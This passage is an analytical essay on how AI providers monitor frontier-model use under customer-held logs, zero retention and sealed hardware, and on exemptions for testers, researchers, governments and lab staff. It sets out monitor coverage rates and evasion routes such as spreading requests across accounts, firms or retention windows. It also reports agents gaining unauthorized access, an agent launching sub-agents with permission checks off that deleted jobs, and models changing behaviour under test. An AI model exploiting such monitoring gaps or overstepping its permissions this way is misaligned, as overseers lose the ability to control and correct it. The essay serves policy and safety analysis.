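4. OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules against the customer.

OpenAI said in August that it was also developing a version for customers who would rather not run the storage themselves. OpenAI would keep the copies on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. OpenAI's software would still have to use those keys to scan the text, so the customer would be relying on OpenAI to run only the software it had described.

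The short alert gives OpenAI enough information to act but not enough to understand what happened. If a bank's OpenAI account set off a severe cyberattack alert, OpenAI could suspend the account, but it couldn't tell whether an attacker or the bank's own security testers had triggered the alert. The bank can look up the conversations in its own records and may send some of them to OpenAI to explain or appeal.

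The Next Web pointed out in August that outsiders could not check whether the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. OpenAI had promised to publish a technical white paper in September.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system also stores each prompt and Claude's answer in the customer's own cloud storage, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated software then examines a rolling window of this material. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage and add it to the program where it gathers alarms from its other systems. To find out what happened, the team has to open the stored conversations itself.

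The software looks for signs that someone has stolen a password or key, as well as for attempts to develop weapons. It can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Pogorelec illustrates the need for such a system with an operation described in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by handing tasks to other agents, and it kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one of those agents would have covered only a small part of the attack.

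Anthropic offers the storage, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review as separate options, so two firms that both use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have quite different protection. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a firm that creates its own key can replace it, audit its use and remove Anthropic's access to it. According to Anthropic, the firm's cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. The firm could therefore notice if something had opened thousands of records at night, but the log wouldn't show what the software did with the text.

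Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and give up some features. According to Anthropic, customers who use the system for zero retention can't submit large batches of requests or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. If they use their own key, they also can't use structured outputs (answers forced into a fixed format) on the most capable models.

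The largest burden may be staff time. Suppose a bank has 50,000 sessions a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Its security team would get 50 false alerts a day and, at ten minutes each, would spend more than eight hours clearing them. If the software wrongly flagged only one session in 100,000, the team would get one false alert every two days on average.

Only the firm can act on a Safety Case. Anthropic's checks on each request can still block one that is recognizably dangerous, but the firm has to respond to a pattern that appears only across many requests. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) quotes a security chief at Wells Fargo who approves of this arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

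A cloud company can have more power than Anthropic over customers who buy through it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. Customers who are eligible for Anthropic's system get zero retention from Amazon until December 31, 2026. For everyone else, Amazon may store all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. Amazon doesn't share the stored content with Anthropic. It may also email customers to ask about suspected violations and suspend those who don't reply.

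For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. That is much less intrusive than storing everything, but it can't reveal an attack made up of requests that each looked harmless.

### Sealed hardware and proof of which software runs

Both systems leave the customer trusting a company's description of its software. Confidential computing can replace part of that trust with a technical check. The processor encrypts the memory that a protected program uses and keeps the key inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only scrambled data. A user hundreds of miles away still needs to know that such a chip is at the other end and that the right program is running on it. Attestation provides the proof:

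1. When the protected machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The software creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one inside the sealed area.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. It signs with a secret that is unique to the chip and that the manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software.
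5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software copied every chat to the police, its fingerprint would still match. Someone therefore has to inspect the software, and the operator has to publish enough of it to make inspection possible.

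Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, so that its own staff cannot read what users send. The service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's processor. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers and lists each version in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. The servers keep no content after they answer, and Apple left out the tools that administrators would normally use to inspect a server.

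Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in sealed areas of its data centres for features on Pixel phones. NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to review the design, concluded that Google had done a good job of limiting the risk to users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. This exception matters because Google designs the hardware, writes the software and owns the data centres.

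Apple and Meta also hide who is asking. They send requests through a relay run by another company and use anonymous tokens to show that a request comes from a genuine user. This makes it difficult for a dishonest employee to pick out one person's chats, but also difficult to link two requests from the same person, which cross-request detection requires. A sealed service could store an account's earlier requests and compare them inside the hardware, but its designers would have to give up some of this anonymity.

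Sealed hardware has known weaknesses. The software inside can contain bugs. An observer can sometimes learn about protected data from how long an operation takes, or guess the topic of a chat from the size and timing of the encrypted answer. In 2025, several university groups extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. Some of them recovered signing keys, which an attacker could use to forge proof that an unprotected machine is secure.

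Those last attacks require physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers don't promise to prevent them. They would be hard for a hacker in another country or a curious engineer at a desk, but not for the company that owns the data centre. Sealed hardware therefore helps a bank that worries about leaks and careless staff a lot, but it is less useful to a government that thinks the provider itself might be ordered to spy on it.

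### An intruder with three accounts

Suppose a thief has stolen the logins for three accounts at an engineering firm and wants to break into a hospital. On Monday he uses the first account to ask about a weakness in file-transfer software that the hospital runs. On Wednesday he uses the second to get help with a program for controlling computers remotely. On Friday he uses the third to ask how security products recognize such programs. The firm's engineers often ask similar questions, so a classifier that examines one request at a time lets all three through. Assume that software that could compare the three requests would detect the plan within an hour of Friday's question.

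With ordinary logs, the provider gets the alert on Friday. One of its approved reviewers can read the conversations, suspend the accounts and call the firm. This keeps the hospital safe, but it means a stranger reads some of the firm's work.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has no text to compare. The firm might notice logins from an unfamiliar location, or its own software might have kept a record. Otherwise, someone at the hospital will probably be the first to learn of the plan.

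With customer-held logs, the firm's security team gets the alert on Friday. The team can more easily ask the three employees whether they sent the questions than the provider's reviewer can. But if nobody checks the queue until Monday, the thief has the whole weekend, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about five hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI could suspend the accounts on Friday night based only on the alert's category and severity, while under Anthropic's the firm has to suspend them itself.

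Sealed hardware that doesn't store earlier requests would not detect the thief, because it would check each of the three requests separately and each would pass.

A patient thief can also defeat a system that does compare requests. If the system keeps requests for 30 days and he asks three questions 16 days apart, the first is deleted before he asks the third. The software could keep a short note about each suspicious request after deleting the text, but the firm would then be keeping a record for longer than it agreed to.

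### When the firm itself is the wrongdoer

Now suppose the firm's managers sent the same three questions because they want to rob the hospital.

With provider logs, the provider gets the same alert and can still suspend the accounts, though it would now be wiser to warn the hospital than the firm. ZDR and sealed hardware without memory still fail to detect the plan.

Anthropic's system is worse than one that misses the planning, because the Safety Case warns the planners that their questions have begun to look suspicious. They can then switch to another model or phrase the next question more carefully. An honest security chief might resign or call the police, but Anthropic can't count on that.

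OpenAI could still suspend the accounts. The managers might then appeal, say that the hospital had hired them to test its defences, and send a forged contract with a few harmless conversations. OpenAI couldn't open the other conversations to check, but it could ask the hospital or insist on seeing all the flagged conversations before restoring access. A suspension pressures the firm to explain itself, which Anthropic's system does not do.

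| Arrangement | An intruder uses three accounts | The firm's managers are behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The provider can read the requests and suspend the accounts on Friday | The provider can do the same, and warn the hospital |
| ZDR | Nobody at the provider connects the requests | Nobody at the provider connects the requests |
| Customer-held logs, Anthropic's system | The firm gets a Safety Case on Friday and has to act on it | The planners get the Safety Case |
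| Customer-held logs, OpenAI's system | The firm gets the full alert; OpenAI can also suspend the accounts | OpenAI can suspend the accounts but needs the planners' help to see the content |
| Sealed hardware without memory | Nobody connects the requests | Nobody connects the requests |

A guilty firm could also interfere with the evidence, since it controls the storage. A provider can detect this cheaply by keeping a running fingerprint. Each time the system saves a record rₙ, it computes

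hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is a standard function that turns any text into a short number in such a way that nobody can find a different text with the same result. The provider keeps only the latest number, which reveals nothing useful about the content. If the firm later changes or deletes a record, the software will get a different number when it repeats the calculation. The firm could also withdraw the provider's access to the key, but the provider would know at once because its software could no longer open anything. In both cases a sensible contract would let the provider stop the service until the firm explained what had happened.

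Managers may still have reasons to take a Safety Case seriously. It is a dated record that the firm received a warning, and having ignored it would look very bad if someone at the hospital later sued. This could influence a careless firm more than a criminal one, which would probably delete the Safety Case.

How much this weakness matters depends on who gets the exemption. A bank that regulators inspect every year is much less likely to order a burglary than an unknown company with two directors. Some products also put a second company between the user and Anthropic. If a software maker runs the logs for its clients and receives the alerts, an alert about a dishonest client goes to someone the client doesn't employ. The software maker may be reluctant to lose a paying customer, but it's still a better choice to review the alert than the client under suspicion.

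An individual employee could more easily hide her requests from her employer by signing in to Claude Code with a personal account, unless the firm had blocked such logins. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that the arrangement does not cover developers who sign in this way. Her requests would go into Anthropic's ordinary consumer records, where Anthropic could find them but her employer could not.

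### What the designs leave unsettled

Anthropic describes its system as "the best of both worlds", combining the privacy of zero retention with the safety of monitoring over time. That description is nearly accurate for a large, honest firm that fears thieves and rogue agents. Most of the firm's remaining doubts are about what the software does after it decrypts the text.

A promise that employees can't read the records depends on controlling changes to the software, since an engineer who could add a line to the scanner could make it send out whatever it read. Running the scanner inside sealed hardware could help, because the customer's storage could then release the key only after checking the scanner's fingerprint, and a changed scanner wouldn't get the key. In a talk, Tetali proposes using confidential computing and attestation for safety checks like this, but lists software updates among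 the unsolved problems. A provider may need to change its scanner within hours of discovering a new attack, while a customer's auditor may want weeks to inspect the change.

The customer also doesn't know exactly what the scanner is looking for. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither lab had disclosed its specific criteria for a cyberattack or for unsafe use. A lab could hide the criteria from attackers and still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that customers could see when the criteria changed and ask an auditor to check the new version.

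NCC Group's review of Google's system suggests that such an audit is feasible. An auditor of OpenAI's or Anthropic's system would also need to test how often the scanner is wrong, because a scanner can be perfectly private and still flag hundreds of innocent people. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use customers' stored content to train its models or classifiers. This is good for privacy, but it makes the scanner's mistakes harder for Anthropic to find by itself, and the company will learn about many of them only if customers choose to report them.

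Anthropic's own terms are also unclear about whether it can keep flagged conversations from customers in the new system. The company says that neither it nor the cloud companies retain these customers' data. But its developer documentation says that it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the American law on health records). The documentation calls the new system "EFS ZDR", so the exception, read literally, applies to it. The sentence may be left over from the older arrangement, now called "Legacy ZDR", but a law firm should get the answer in writing before it sends Claude its clients' papers.

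Appeals are mostly a problem with OpenAI's system. Anthropic's customers clear their own false alerts, but this also means Anthropic can't stop a customer who is misusing the model. An OpenAI customer whose account has been suspended by mistake may have to show OpenAI the text that the system was built to hide. For a law firm, that text may be privileged, and showing it to an outsider may put the privilege at risk, so the firm has to choose between regaining access and protecting its client's secret. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could spare the firm that choice by reading the flagged passages and telling OpenAI only whether the alert was justified.

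### Patterns across different customers

Dividing the record among customers creates another gap, because an attacker can spread his work over several firms. In the earlier illustration, fifteen independent clues on one account raised the chance that it was malicious to 77 percent. If the attacker leaves three clues at each of five firms, and software compares requests only within each firm, the chance that any one account is malicious stays at about 0.08 percent. No security team would investigate an account at that level, although anyone who combined the five records would see an attack.

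Anthropic once had a tool called Clio for finding patterns across many users. It described the tool in December 2024, long before the dispute over its strongest models. Clio had Claude summarize each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software grouped similar summaries, and Claude wrote a title and description for each group. Clio dropped groups with too few people in them, and a final check removed any remaining private details. Analysts could then browse the groups without opening the conversations. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with about 94 percent accuracy.

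Anthropic also used Clio to find misuse that other checks had missed. One group of accounts was using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, which clearly broke the rules only when the conversations were viewed together. Anthropic found false alarms in the same way, including conversations about job applications and fantasy games that its classifiers had wrongly flagged.

But Clio would not have solved the problem of the five firms. A minimum group size that protects the one patient with a rare disease also protects the one person planning an attack. When Anthropic used Clio for safety investigations, it let a small number of authorized staff see more detail. Clio also excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, which are the customers the new systems serve. A later overview, C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, lists a similar "privacy-preserving traffic analysis",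 called Claude Insights, among Anthropic's safeguards.

Providers could recover some of these patterns without pooling everyone's documents. Security companies already warn their clients about internet addresses and files that attackers have used elsewhere. The scanner at each firm could send the provider a scrambled fingerprint of any suspicious address or piece of code, and the provider could look for matches. This would catch an attacker who reuses his tools, but not one who asks Claude to write a new tool for every victim, which is becoming easy. To find him, software would have to compare the meaning of requests across firms that were each promised separate storage under separate keys. Banks that agreed to a scanner for their own records may not agree to have them compared with other firms' records.

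## Testers, security researchers and governments as candidates for exemption

Customer-held logs give banks and law firms most of the confidentiality they need. Independent testers, security researchers and governments have other reasons to ask for an exemption. Four questions help to judge a claim from any of them:

1. What does monitoring spoil for this group?
2. Would a narrower protection do?
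3. Who else watches the group?
4. What follows if someone steals or abuses its access?

Almost every customer would like more privacy, so a customer asking for an exemption should identify a specific harm and the part of monitoring that causes it. If stored records cause the harm, for example, the provider can keep fewer of them and still run its classifiers. When a narrower protection would work, a full exemption adds risk for other people with little extra benefit to the customer.

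The last two questions are meant to protect those other people. They lose less protection when a provider stops monitoring a group that a court or regulator already supervises. A thief could also steal an honest group's password, so the provider should estimate how much harm the thief could do with the account before anyone noticed.

### Keeping the exam from the student

Independent testers measure what models can do and whether their safeguards work. If a lab sees the test questions in advance, it can train a model on them, and a high score then shows only that the model was trained on the test.

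The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its reasoning puzzles and hides the rest. To test a frontier model on the hidden puzzles, it has to send them to the lab's computers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore requires zero data retention (ZDR) from every provider it tests. The foundation accepts that some puzzles may leak anyway, which is why it calls the hidden set "semi-private". It releases a new version of the test roughly once a year and compares models' scores on the public and hidden puzzles, because a narrowing gap may mean the hidden ones have leaked.

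The foundation declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the ZDR rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the foundation promised to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It evidently found a way, since ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 89.2 percent on the second version of the test, Fable 5.1 at 90 percent and Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent.

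The list doesn't give the retention terms behind its scores, but Anthropic most likely granted an exemption. From September it offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models, and under its documentation it can also authorize ZDR on these models case by case. Claude Opus 5, which the foundation tested in July, raised no such problem because it was not a Covered Model.

The foundation had reason to want ZDR even though Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data without permission. A 30-day record wouldn't compromise the test if Anthropic keeps that promise, but the foundation is grading Anthropic, which gains from a high score, and outsiders can't check what it does with a stored copy. ZDR is also only a promise, and the puzzles pass through Anthropic's machines either way, but it leaves less for a thief to steal or an engineer to use by mistake.

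Customer-held logs would probably protect the puzzles about as well. The foundation would store the logs itself, and a scanner that searches for cyberattacks is unlikely to flag a puzzle made of coloured squares.

It is harder to say who else watches testers. A panel of three professors reviews the foundation's policy but not every result, no regulator inspects the foundation, and AI labs are among its donors. But the damage from a stolen key would be fairly small, because the foundation tests models that the public can already buy, with the ordinary safeguards on. It spends at most $10,000 on a run, whereas the thief who stole METR's key used sixty times that amount. If the provider set a similar spending limit on the exempt account and ended the exemption when the run finished, a thief would gain very little.

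### When the test itself looks like misuse

Other testers ask about dangerous subjects on purpose, and for them having answers blocked may be a bigger problem than having them stored. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity. Changing the logs would not have prevented these refusals. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when a weaker Claude model answered the ones it refused, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

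ZDR also protects these testers least. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under ZDR, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons consists largely of content that classifiers should flag. So the questions that would do the most harm if leaked are the most likely to be kept. Anthropic could fix this by registering the test beforehand and encrypting flagged content with a key that the tester holds.

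If a lab can watch in real time as a tester attacks its safeguards, it can repair each weakness within hours. That is good for the public, but the final score no longer measures a single version of the filter. Sealing the record until the tester reports would prevent this without requiring an unmonitored account, and an independent reviewer could open it early in an emergency.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the risks that labs fear from giving testers access. The researchers wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier labs. They rate even the simplest access, sending questions and reading answers, as a high risk for jailbreaks and a medium risk for stolen credentials.

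Hurel and colleagues propose controls that would monitor testers more closely than most ordinary customers are monitored. The controls include logging and reviewing test sessions, reviewing patterns in the questions, requiring hardware security keys, and making every credential expire automatically. Someone would also assess a tester's own security before it gets access.

The framework makes the developer responsible for reviewing question patterns, which conflicts with what the ARC Prize Foundation wants, because a developer that reviews them learns a lot about the test. But the framework treats session logging as a joint responsibility, which allows a compromise. The tester could hold the log, the provider's software could scan it, and someone outside both organisations could read it if the software found something serious.

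Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets labs keep records of outside evaluators' test runs but limits how they may use them. According to Hurel and colleagues, labs that sign the code promise these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The labs may examine the test runs only to assess systemic risk, and may not train on them without permission.

The case for keeping a record of testers' use gets stronger as their access gets deeper. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a meeting in May 2026, reports a concern that models can recognize a test and change their behaviour. Participants thought evaluators might need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal workings. Somebody who steals that access gets far more than a subscriber does. An agent can also do damage when nobody has stolen access. On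 July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A tester who lets an agent practise hacking should at least log every connection it makes, even if the test questions are secret.

The RUSI framework leaves out government regulators. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, make their own arrangements with the labs, which in CAISI's case are voluntary agreements. Some questions a government would like to ask are state secrets, so a promise about logs is unlikely to satisfy it. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons dealt with this by testing Claude inside a top-secret computing environment. It later worked with Anthropic on a better safeguard, a classifier for nuclear questions, and contributed a list of warning signs without sharing its secret tests.

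### Trust to do more

Security researchers mostly want fewer refusals, because defending a program often means finding out how to attack it. Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted researchers past some of their filters.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Founding partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, and Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for the first Mythos model, says that classifiers still monitor these partners' exchanges for misuse but don't block them.

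Partners' use of the Mythos models is subject to the same compulsory 30-day record as use of the Fable models. The temporary zero-data-retention offer does not cover the Mythos models, although Anthropic now lets eligible organisations use them with customer-held logs. A vetted partner therefore faces fewer restrictions than a Fable customer but gets no more privacy.

A separate scheme covers less powerful models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that the company's Cyber Verification Program already reduces safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted defenders, and that access to Mythos-class models will follow.

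OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels when the company expanded it in May 2026. Most people used GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as the most permissive version, intended for work such as authorised attacks on a client's network. Its users had to accept stricter verification and monitoring. OpenAI still blocked some requests, such as those for help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

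OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval for the programme is separate from zero data retention (ZDR) and tells customers to discuss retention with their OpenAI contact. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak, and its current rules also say that membership does not grant ZDR. Members may use their access only for internal security work, in the accounts and projects named in their approval, and may not pass it on to their own customers.

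Both companies are right to keep the two kinds of trust separate. Suppose a thief with a stolen key sends 100 harmful requests. On an ordinary account, the filter stops 90, and a review of the record stops five of the other ten. On an account with the filter off, the review stops 50 of the 100. With neither the filter nor the record, all 100 succeed. These figures are invented, but whenever a filter stops many harmful requests, removing it makes the record more valuable.

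### A list of unrepaired flaws

Security researchers have good reason to fear a stored record, because their conversations describe weaknesses in software that people still use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that finding these weaknesses is no longer the slowest step, and that defenders now struggle to verify, report and repair them. If a Glasswing partner finds five serious flaws a day and each takes 90 days to repair, a 30-day log describes 150 flaws, all still open. A central store of logs from dozens of partners would be one of the most useful things a hostile intelligence service could steal.

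Zero retention would remove that danger, but much narrower measures would too. A large partner can keep the log in its own storage, where it presumably already lists the same flaws. For a smaller partner, the provider could delete the technical details once its scanner has checked them, and keep only who asked, when, and which system the work concerned.

The target is the most useful thing to record, because attackers and honest testers send similar requests but only the testers have permission to test the target. OpenAI already forbids members to test systems they neither own nor have explicit authorization to test. A provider could have members register the systems they are allowed to test in advance, and use software to compare an agent's connections with that list. The software would raise an alarm if an agent went from the client's server to a hospital's, without flagging thousands of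 ordinary requests. This method is less effective when the user copies the attack program and runs it elsewhere.

How much oversight a security researcher has depends on where she works. A bank's security team is overseen by managers, auditors and regulators. A consultant usually answers to the client who hired her. An independent researcher may answer to nobody, and if she holds the logs of her own use, she also receives the alerts about it. She could reasonably get the more permissive model, but the logs should go to the provider or another outsider.

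Account theft is the greatest danger for this group, since its accounts combine strong models with weak filters. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that from June 1, 2026, OpenAI required approved users to adopt phishing-resistant authentication, a form of login that a fake website can't capture. This makes theft harder but doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who takes over a computer after its owner has logged in.

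### Governments and the Pentagon dispute

Some government work is too secret for a provider to log at all. An intelligence officer can't type the name of a source in a foreign ministry into a system that a private company monitors. Even an alert that left out the conversation's content could show that an agency had become interested in something on a particular night. If the provider is foreign, its government might order it to hand over the data it holds.

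Among government bodies, military and intelligence agencies have the strongest claim to exemption. They can run a model on a classified network that its developer cannot see into. Most government work is less sensitive. A tax office or a school authority holds confidential files, as a bank does, and logs held by the customer should suit all three.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a provider gives up when the customer is a government. According to The Next Web, it began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. SoftwareSeni reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude them from its contracts.

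Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

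Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about permitted uses, but a limit on use means little if nobody can check it. In March, an Anthropic executive told a court that the company could neither see what military users typed into Claude nor switch the model off during an operation. If that is right, Anthropic could not have monitored compliance with its two conditions even if the Pentagon had agreed to them, and would have had to take the military's word. The conditions would still have had some value, because an officer who knows that a contract forbids something may refuse to do it.

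The appeals court's reasoning concerns a provider's influence over a model, and a provider can monitor a model without being able to change it. The military could give a provider copies of selected records but no access to the running system. However, an agency that considers its supplier a danger is unlikely to want the supplier's staff reading its logs. If the ruling survives, other agencies will probably cite it when they want to deny a provider all access.

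OpenAI says it has kept some oversight under its own agreement with the Pentagon. When it announced the agreement at the end of February 2026, it said it would serve its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and keep employees with security clearances involved. On those terms, the military's use is monitored, though confidential. OpenAI's conditions also ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

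The public can't tell how much those cleared employees see. If one of them found a breach, secrecy law would bar her from publishing it or even describing it to a colleague without clearance. She could report it to an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from inside, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. OpenAI might also hesitate to act against the Pentagon because of its budget and its power over OpenAI's contracts, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

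### Who should watch the agencies

The best argument against letting providers monitor governments is about authority as much as secrecy. Voters can remove a government and judges can stop it from breaking the law, but nobody elected the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be strange if an employee in San Francisco could suspend an army's planning system because a classifier had wrongly flagged an order. Such a false alarm could get soldiers killed, whereas at a bank it might only delay work for an afternoon.

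But this is an argument for choosing a different monitor, because the third question in the test is hardest for governments. A provider can call the police if a company misuses a model, but the police may side with an intelligence agency that does the same. An alert that goes only to the agency's director is useless if the director ordered the misuse. Misuse could range from spying on an ex-wife to, at the extreme, helping officials seize power.

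AI also removes an unplanned check on government agencies, which used to need many people's cooperation for large abuses. Any of those people might object or tell a reporter. Suppose an agency wants to read ten million private messages. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 42 analysts. With a good model, one official could do it alone.

Cases from before frontier AI suggest that logs help expose misuse. In 2005 the US National Security Agency gave a member of the military access to its intercepts, and on his first day he looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit caught him four days later. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched a database of foreign-intelligence intercepts more than 278,000 times, including searches for crime victims, protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional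 campaign. Reviewers could find these abuses because the systems recorded what users searched for, but by then the people affected had already lost their privacy.

Overseers who work in secret can also approve things they shouldn't. From 2006 a secret court authorized the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and members of Congress's intelligence committees knew about it. Most of the public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013, and two years later an appeals court held that the law had never permitted it. The judges and legislators had access to the facts, but they heard mainly from the government, and no one argued the other side. A security-cleared lawyer whose job is to argue against the agency would help.

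A president can dismiss the inspectors general who oversee federal agencies. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. An agency that wants to use an AI system without the provider's monitoring should therefore have more than one outside overseer, and no one person should be able to dismiss them all.

A classified AI system could give these overseers better evidence than they have had before. The network can log every request and every action an agent takes, and the running fingerprint described earlier for customer-held logs would work here too. The system could send the latest fingerprint to a court and a legislative committee each day, so that officials could not later rewrite the log unnoticed. Inspectors with clearances could read a random sample of the log, along with anything the scanning software had flagged as matching a legislature-approved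 list of forbidden uses.

If inspectors reviewed the logs of a government agency's AI use, the provider would not see the agency's operations, and the agency would give up little secrecy, since the inspectors already handle its secrets. An official could still use a second, unlogged model, so overseers need a list of every frontier model the agency runs. The provider can help check that list because it knows how many copies it has delivered.

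Those copies also create a risk of theft, which a sealed-off log can't address. A model on a government's own machines is a set of files that a spy or a disloyal employee could steal. Hurel and colleagues rate access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft. Someone who copied the files could run the model anywhere, without a filter or a record. The provider may have only a weak claim to inspect the agency's prompts, but it can reasonably insist on strict security for the machines and on being told immediately if anyone has copied the model.

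## Lab employees, contractors and executives

People who work for the companies that build frontier models have the earliest and freest access to them, including some models that are never sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos.

Some staff also use "helpful-only" models, which labs train to follow instructions but do not train to refuse requests. Labs need these models to measure dangerous abilities, because a tester cannot learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. If the lab's filters are also off, a helpful-only model will help with almost anything it can do.

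The labs also run the monitoring themselves. When a bank uses a model, its requests pass through software that another company controls, but some engineers at a lab can change the software that checks their own requests. An insider may therefore have access to a stronger model than any customer, with fewer restrictions and less independent oversight.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out on August 14 and covers events up to July 15. No rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, so Anthropic's record may look worse than others' only because it is public.

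### How much internal use anyone checks

Anthropic has two Claude-based monitors that review its staff's AI use after it happens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists how much each one covered. The first reads only the model's output, including its reasoning. It checked all output from the most common agent programs when the model was using extended thinking, and 5 percent of output from other tool use. The second also reads the prompts. It checked whatever the first monitor had flagged, a quarter of the potentially harmful actions in common coding programs, 0.2 percent of other requests involving tools, and about 0.02 percent of everything else.

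Prompts matter most for catching a dishonest person, because they contain the instructions. If an employee sends 100 requests of the kind sampled at 0.2 percent, the second monitor has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.998^100) of picking at least one at random. Another filter then discards false alarms, and people review about 50 agent runs a week. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this filter also discarded most of the true alarms in two of Anthropic's tests.

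The monitors mainly look for misbehavior by the model, including deception, sabotage, attempts to avoid observation and serious violations of what the user wanted. A model that faithfully helps an employee do something terrible has not violated the user's wishes. The monitors also look for attempts to weaken Anthropic's security, which could expose some dishonest employees, but an employee could do a lot of harm outside the company without weakening its security.

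In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitors did not cover those agents either. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

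At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These changes address the mistake in this incident, but it is harder to stop an employee who deliberately avoids the monitors.

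### The contractor gap

The largest known gap involved Anthropic's contractors. Labs pay outside workers to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

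The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the recording of flags as well as the blocking, so nothing suspicious reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It also says that before April 2026 someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, a person paid to try to make the model misbehave.

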